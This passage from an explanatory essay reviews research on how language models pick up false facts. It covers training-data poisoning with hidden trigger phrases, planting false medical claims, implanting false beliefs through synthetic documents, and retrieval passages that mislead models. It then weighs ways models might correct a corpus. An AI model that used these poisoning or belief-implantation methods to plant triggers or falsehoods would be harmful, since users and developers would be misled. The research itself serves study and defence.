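Researchers can measure more cleanly how much text it takes to change a model when they control all of its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant a *trigger response*, in which the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears and then produces gibberish.

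Models of every size learned the response from 250 documents, but not from 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. For simple trigger responses, this is strong evidence against the usual assumption in earlier studies that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. That assumption implied that large models would be much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a different trigger response to a finished model, even with a hundred times as much clean data.

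The finding that 250 documents can plant a response to a trigger phrase does not show that 250 documents can make any model believe any falsehood. The trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so extra clean text does not contradict the planted response. A false date of birth, however, competes with every document that gives the right one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that models resolve such conflicts by how often each claim appears. A small, fixed number of documents might therefore be enough to plant a false claim about something nobody else has written about, but probably not to replace a well-known fact.

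A false answer also doesn't imply a hidden trigger, since a model that has learned a wrong date of birth may give it to everyone who asks. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more documents.

### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues planted false medical claims in a training set, which is closer to the problem of a corrupted encyclopedia. The US health agency AHRQ's summary of the study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), concludes that even a small amount of misinformation can produce models that could endanger patients. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research team works, corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to raise the risk of medical harm significantly. One of the team's examples of misinformation was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull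 without anaesthesia.

Standard medical benchmarks did not show which models had been trained on the false claims. This is unsurprising if the false claims concern a few topics and the test questions are spread across medicine. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for clinicians, reasonably concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

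A rise in harmful answers is better evidence than gibberish that the models' factual claims have changed. But it doesn't show whether the models would apply the falsehoods to a new problem, or stick to them if a doctor objected.

The team also built a way to screen a model's answers by comparing them with a *knowledge graph*, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, so about 81 of every 1,000 harmful passages would get through. That figure doesn't measure how often the screen flagged sound advice.

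Screening protects readers without retraining the model, and it works on any company's model. But it is also a form of corpus anchoring, because the knowledge graph becomes the reference corpus for medical answers. Someone has to keep the graph accurate and up to date. If it still contained an old view, a correct answer based on new research could look wrong.

### How firmly a trained-in falsehood holds

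Slocum and colleagues tested whether models use implanted falsehoods or merely repeat them. For each of 24 false claims, they separately trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news events to incorrect physics. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

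The models generally applied the claims in tasks where the claims mattered only indirectly. For the cake claim, these tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The models also mostly kept to the claims when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense. When a second model pointed out contradictions in four-turn debates, the retrained models often argued back. Longer reasoning didn't reliably lead them to reject the claims either. One model noted that 350°F was the common advice, then settled on 450°F.

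Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law in physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text containing the law, it identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues also looked in the models' internal activity for signs that the implanted claims were false. Their strictest test picked out most of the implanted claims, but none of those about events after the model's original training, and only two of the five about earlier news. The most plausible claims were the hardest to distinguish from real knowledge. Wikipedia's editors are also least likely to notice plausible falsehoods.

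Models needed much more text than in the trigger experiments. They typically began to accept a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while a typical Wikipedia error is one sentence in one article. Giving Wikipedia extra weight in training would repeat that sentence only a few times.

Models trained on paraphrases of a single text recalled the false claim about as well when asked directly as models trained on varied documents, but they used it much less in other tasks. If this holds for ordinary training, an error that spreads from Wikipedia into newspapers, books and blogs, as the "Brazilian aardvark" did, could affect more of what a model does than an error that stays in one article, however often a developer repeats that article.

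The models accepted the false claims to much the same degree whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. A developer who wants a model to favour an encyclopedia because it is reputable may therefore have to create that preference, through repetition or rewards. However, other work cited in the paper found that models lean towards trustworthy-looking sources, so the question isn't settled.

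The experiments also favoured the falsehoods, because the documents all supported the same claim and came at the end of training. In a Wikipedia snapshot, true sentences usually contradict a false one, sometimes in the same article. These results show how firmly a model can hold a falsehood it has absorbed, but not how often it absorbs one from a corpus.

### False facts in the prompt

Models stick to a fact less firmly when it is supplied in the prompt than when they are trained on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared models trained on a false fact with an ordinary model that had the fact in its prompt. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. When the ordinary model went along with the false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. When a user questioned an answer and then cited authoritative sources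 against it, the trained models kept asserting the false fact more often than the ordinary model did.

Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a failure if it mentioned the prompt, because they wanted models to treat the false facts as real during safety tests. But naming the source helps users of an anchored chatbot, because they then know where to check the claim.

Training can make a model treat facts in its prompt as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of invented facts, with the relevant fact placed in the prompt. When they then gave it facts it had never seen, it treated them as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It was still easier to argue out of a false fact than a model trained on that fact. But the result shows that a developer who trains a model to rely smoothly on supplied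 text could also make it less likely to mention where the text came from.

### Wrong passages from retrieval

Most people don't argue with a chatbot's answer, so a falsehood the model holds only weakly can still mislead them. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered questions using retrieved text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The experimenters first found which questions each model could answer correctly from memory, then supplied passages that contradicted those answers. When all the passages were wrong, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 56.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 56.3%. Even one wrong passage out of three made the models more likely to abandon a correct answer.

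Both models are now old, and newer ones may be misled less often by false passages, especially if they check them against other sources. The tests used sets of passages that were all wrong, which can also happen in real use. A chatbot that retrieves only from Wikipedia may find a single article on an obscure person, and if that article is wrong, nothing else in the prompt will contradict it.

A model may also follow a bad passage because its instructions require it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the supplied text. When given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer all 147 times, even though it could answer many of the questions from memory. It was about six percentage points more accurate with no passages than with clean passages retrieved in the normal way, because the search sometimes missed the relevant text. For example, it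 could name the San Francisco 49ers as the team the American football player Kaepernick had played for when it had no passages, but when given passages, it said it didn't have enough information.

Strict anchoring can therefore make answers worse even when everything in the corpus is true. A looser instruction would let the model fall back on what it learned in training, but would also allow more of the unsupported claims that anchoring is meant to prevent.

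According to the review for clinicians, a retrieved page can also contain instructions that change a model's behaviour, a risk that has little to do with facts. For tools already in use, the review describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data.

### After somebody fixes the corpus

Correcting an article usually corrects the answers of a chatbot that retrieves it, unless the chatbot searches a stored copy, such as last month's snapshot.

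Correcting Wikipedia does not change a model that has already trained on the false version. The developer can train a new model on a corrected snapshot, but the old model may stay in use for months. If the developer had also rewarded the model for agreeing with the old snapshot, they would have to replace that snapshot in the grader too, or the next round of training would reward the same error.

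Further training on the correct text might fix the existing model with less compute than training a new one. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a planted trigger response, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They didn't test whether such responses survive the safety training that developers normally add. A false fact could fade faster than a trigger response, because the new text would contradict it directly. However, neither Souly and colleagues nor Slocum and colleagues corrected a corpus and measured how much training a model then needed.

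The developer could also leave the model unchanged and supply the corrected article whenever someone asks about the subject. The experiment with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gives some reason for optimism, since retrieved text often overrode what the models had learned. But that experiment tested false passages against correct knowledge. Slocum and colleagues' models held to their implanted beliefs in debate, which suggests that a deeply implanted falsehood might be harder to displace. The falsehood could also return whenever the chatbot answered without searching.

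Retrieval tends to pass on errors strongly but briefly, while training may pass them on weakly but for a long time. For either route,

*false answers = questions per day × days exposed × chance of repeating the error*

Suppose people ask a chatbot about a subject 100 times a day, and a false claim stays in the subject's Wikipedia article for ten days. If the chatbot retrieves the article and repeats the claim 57% of the time, it gives 570 false answers. If a model trained on a snapshot from those ten days repeats the claim only 5% of the time but is used for 300 days, it gives 1,500. If editors had removed the claim after 42 minutes, the first chatbot would have given about two false answers, but the trained model would still give 1,500 if its snapshot was taken during those 42 minutes.

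The 57% is close to the measured figures for wholly wrong passages, but the 5% is invented. If the true figure were below 1.9%, training would do less harm than retrieval in the ten-day case. It may well be that low for a single sentence that other sources contradict. Brazilek and colleagues' experiments can't be used to estimate it, because the researchers gave the edits so much weight and never examined a chatbot's answers.

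Developers also have to find out which of a model's claims need correcting. This is easier with retrieval, because a citation can lead them back to the article. Alber and colleagues' results suggest that a developer's usual benchmarks may not reveal an error the model learned in training.

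## Can models correct the corpus: tests of the alternatives to copying it

A model that only copies its corpus can't be more accurate than the corpus on the claims it copies. To do better, it must sometimes disagree with the text and usually be right when it does. Researchers have tested some of the skills this requires, mostly on small or older models.

### Training on text the model judges factual

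*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares two kinds of text for making a finished model more factual: trusted text from Wikipedia, and text the model wrote itself, with the doubtful claims removed. The researchers tested three small models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B) on biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms.

To make the second kind of text, each model wrote ten answers about every subject. The researchers split the answers into atomic facts, filtered them, and had another model join the remaining facts into paragraphs. One filter kept the facts that the subject's Wikipedia article supported. The other used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is supported. After training, the researchers asked the models about new subjects and measured the percentage of the atomic facts in their answers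 that were supported.

| Subject and model | No extra training | Wikipedia text | Model's text, Wikipedia filter | Model's text, probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
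| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms, Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

The probe-filtered text did best in all nine rows, beating Wikipedia text by 12 to 36.5 percentage points. In eight rows, most of that gain came from using the model's own writing, not from replacing the Wikipedia filter with the probe. Even model-written text with facts removed at random beat Wikipedia text in six rows. The researchers suspect that Wikipedia text contains many facts the model barely knows, so training on it teaches the model to make confident claims about unfamiliar subjects.

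Despite these gains, Mistral gave less information with the probe filter. Its biographies shrank from about 63 atomic facts to 10.5, and the number of supported facts in an answer fell from roughly 19 to 8. It also declined to answer 29.3% of the time, up from 1.2%. This was partly because the researchers shortened all the training texts to the same length to make the comparison fair.

Wikipedia was also the standard for grading, so the results don't show that a model can correct it. An automatic checker compared every answer with the subject's Wikipedia article and, like FActScore, penalized true claims that the article contradicted or left out. The probe was also trained on labels that the same checker produced from other Wikipedia articles. The study is good evidence that copying Wikipedia's prose is a poor way to train a model to agree with Wikipedia, but it doesn't show when a model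 should disagree.

A model can benefit from a reference text without copying it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that models judged the factuality of a passage better when they could compare it with the original text, which was usually human-written.

### Using consistency to decide what to learn

An earlier method, *deductive closure training*, could reject a false statement without looking anything up. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama 2 7B in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. The model starts from one statement, writes others that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. The method then finds the most probable set of true and false labels that contains no contradiction, and trains the model on the statements labelled true.

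Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to "*Kick* brought Nadiadwala several debut awards." It gives 40% to an implication, "He won at least two", and 70% to a contradicting statement, "He won only one." If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, and multiplying the probabilities of those labels gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072. If the first is false, the most probable labels are false for the second and true for the third, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168. Because this score is higher, the method rejects the first statement, even though the model gave it a 60% chance.

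On a test of claims about people, places and things, the method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5% without using any trusted text. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached only 77.5%.

But when the starting statement comes from a trusted source, the method treats it as true and discards whatever contradicts it. If developers trusted the old Wikipedia article, the model would learn the false sentence about Nadiadwala and also that he had won at least two awards. Checking for consistency also doesn't catch falsehoods that agree with each other, such as those in a captured encyclopedia's account of a war.

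*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method, which makes a model's labels consistent with one another before training on them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which a very small model detected deceptive answers from GPT-5 better by measuring their coherence than by judging them directly.

### What models do with contradictory passages

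*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) contains 253 questions whose answers depend on which of two Wikipedia passages one reads. For instance, one passage says that three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, a French liqueur, and the other says two. A correct answer had to give both numbers and point out the conflict without choosing a side.

The researchers judged five models' answers to 48 of the questions. When a model had only one of the passages, it gave that passage's answer 83% to 98% of the time. When it had both, it answered correctly 2% to 10% of the time, and mostly gave or favoured one passage's answer. An instruction to watch for contradictions raised the share of correct answers from 10.4% to 43.8% for the best model, Llama 3 70B, but only from 6.3% to 10.4% for GPT-4. Even with the instruction, Llama 3 answered correctly on only 17.6% of the conflicts that required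 some reasoning, such as subtracting the deaths on the *Lusitania* from the number aboard.

Newer models are much better at recognising a conflict when that is their only task. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash label each document separately as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. It correctly identified whether the documents conflicted for about 93% of 2,293 claims. The researchers examined 50 of its apparent errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the test's own labels.

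Acknowledging the conflict in writing was harder. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting web pages on 100 contested subjects and asked for short reports. For about half of the claims in the reports, at least one page supported the claim and another contradicted it. Instructions to hedge, name sources and mention conflicts changed that share by less than two percentage points in either direction. The measure may be too harsh, because it treats "A reports X; B reports Y" as two one-sided claims, though a reader would consider the sentence balanced. The study also didn't test the strongest models now available.

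Telling a model where its sources conflicted and letting it answer again worked better. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the researchers only told it to attend to the evidence. Among the questions with a detected conflict, the method corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages described chewing it as illegal too. The method treats all sources as equally reliable. In a small trial, having a model rate the sources beforehand raised accuracy by only 0.16 points.

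### Recognising biased wording

A slanted article may contain no contradiction. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They used pairs of sentences from Wikipedia's history, one that an editor had marked as biased and the editor's neutral rewrite. Half the test sentences were biased, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Combinations of model and instructions averaged 58% accuracy, and the best reached only 64%. Giving the models the full policy made no significant difference.

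The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral Medium and a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Bayer and Bri note in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* that the study first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and they call GPT-3.5 "by now rather dated". The 64% is therefore a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

It also measures agreement with particular editors, who can be wrong. In a sentence about a herbal medicine clinic, one editor changed "can treat" to "treats", which is a stronger claim. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". Overall, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but it also made many changes that neutrality didn't require. People recruited online preferred its versions, and 70% rated them more neutral. They weren't Wikipedia editors, though, and may have been responding partly to smoother prose.

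The test covered only biased language, so it doesn't show whether models can recognise a slant that comes from leaving facts out.

### Naming the source

A model can attribute a claim to its source instead of asserting it. "According to Wikipedia, *Kick* brought Nadiadwala various debut awards" was true while the article contained that claim, even though the claim itself was false. A model that doubted the article could also repeat the claim this way without being dishonest, and users could trace it to the article.

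Attribution doesn't stop the user from believing the false claim, and it may make the claim more convincing. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. All 13 preferred a fact with a named source to one marked "No source available", although the sources were invented too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when that source is unverified. If people react in the same way, a chatbot that adds "according to Wikipedia" to a vandal's sentence could make users more likely to believe it.

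The attribution also has to be correct, and it names only the immediate source, not the sources behind it. A reader who follows it to Wikipedia may find a footnote that doesn't support the sentence, as happened with Nadiadwala.

### Comparing sources of independent origin

Comparing sources can reveal errors that attribution merely labels, but only if the sources got their information independently. Models are bad at accounting for this. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had little to rely on except the reports they were given. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. The smaller Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, which left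 little room for copies to raise the rate.

In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models usually gave the most weight to claims from governments, then newspapers, then individuals. But repeating a social media user's claim reversed this order, even when both copies came from the same user. With further training and a special prompt, one small model became much less sensitive to repetition.

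Warning a model that its sources are copies can make it too skeptical. When Metales and colleagues added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 hardly changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones. Without the note, it had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to distrust the reports, when the note meant only that three reports should count as one.

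Removing the copies before giving the articles to the model worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, used software to group the copies, and gave the model one article per group. Phi-4's acceptance of copied false claims fell from at least 57% to 9%, and Llama 3.2's from at least 56% to 7%. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for one model and 10 for the other.

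The software is much worse at recognising when ordinary news articles share a source. It identified only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add their own names and figures. A reporter who took "Brazilian aardvark" from Wikipedia and then interviewed a zookeeper would probably look like an independent source. The software also misses outlets that agree on a falsehood without copying one another, which Metales and colleagues call an open problem, and it has nothing to compare when a claim has only one source.

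Still, finding different sources seems worth the effort. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which diverse documents made answers much more accurate, while duplicates and paraphrases helped little.

### Abstaining when sources conflict

A model can also decline to answer when its sources disagree. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that a fair comparison of such models needs two numbers:

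*coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions*

*risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered*

A model that answers only one easy question has a risk of zero but is useless.

Suppose again that 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with something else in Wikipedia, and that half of those are false. If 1% of the remaining facts are false, a model that copies everything has a risk of 2.6%. A model that abstains exactly when there is a conflict has a risk of 1% and a coverage of 96.7%, which is a large reduction in risk for a small loss of coverage. But if 5% of the remaining facts are false, abstaining reduces the risk only from 6.5% to 5%, because it doesn't remove falsehoods that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

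Abstaining when sources conflict would be a bigger problem on the open web. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which searches returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of unambiguous questions. An error on a single website could stop a model from giving a correct answer. On wartime history, a model that compared the Croatian Wikipedia of 2018 with the English one and declined to answer would also treat deniers and historians as equals.

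Models often fail to abstain when they should. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, eight of the 13 models gave the option "Can't be answered" a probability below 10%, even though nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on questions the models should have declined and found that larger models were hardly better. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews evidence that large models tend to give wrong answers instead of declining when the supplied text is insufficient.

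Models seem to handle contradictions better when a separate request checks for them. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) had models calculate tax bills from case descriptions into which the researchers had inserted contradictions. The models ignored these and returned the original answer 63% to 76% of the time. When a second request looked only for missing or contradictory facts and could overrule the calculation, the system abstained in 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases. Accuracy on ordinary cases fell by at most 5.1 points.

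A refusal is more useful if it includes the reason, since "sources disagree" and "I found nothing" call for different next steps. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) describes a method that gives the reason. Among its correct refusals, it mislabeled conflicting evidence as missing evidence in 14.3% of cases and made the opposite error in 18.7%.

### Who checks the model's corrections?

Anyone can see who changed a sentence on Wikipedia, and when. If a model's answer overrides Wikipedia's, users have to trust the company that trained the model, and even the company may not know why the two differ.

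The evidence partly supports this objection. In the neutrality study, GPT-3.5 called too many sentences biased and Mistral Medium too few, whatever instructions they were given. A developer who used either model to correct Wikipedia would also have adopted its standard of neutrality, perhaps without knowing it. Asking a model how it judges sources isn't a reliable way to find out. Schuster and colleagues compared the preferences models stated with those they showed in 195 cases, and the two were opposite in 38. They also caution that no ranking of sources is right in every context, partly because institutions can be captured.

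Copying a corpus doesn't remove the need to trust the developer, who still chooses the corpus, the snapshot and the strength of the reward. But it gives outsiders a public text to check the model against. A model that overrides the corpus could keep most of this advantage by showing the corpus's version beside its own, with the evidence for the change. Outsiders could check a sample of the changes, and Wikipedia's editors could correct the article where the model was right. The editors who tried CLAIRE worked in a similar way, with software finding the conflicts and people deciding between the conflicting claims.

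Overriding the corpus also needs limits, because most of a good encyclopedia is true. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 claims, 300 of them false, and a model reviews them all with the success rates of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on TruthfulQA, fixing 74% of errors and spoiling 2.9% of correct answers. It would fix 222 false claims but spoil about 283 true ones, leaving the corpus with more errors than before. If it instead reviewed only 330 claims with a detected conflict, half of them false, it would fix 122 and spoil about five. The rates would differ on real encyclopedia articles, but reviewing only the conflicts would still put far fewer true claims at risk.

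If a developer left some overrides out of the published record, outsiders could still find many of them by comparing the model's answers with the corpus. A sudden drop in a supported-share score on one subject would show them where to look, but not whether the model or the encyclopedia was right.
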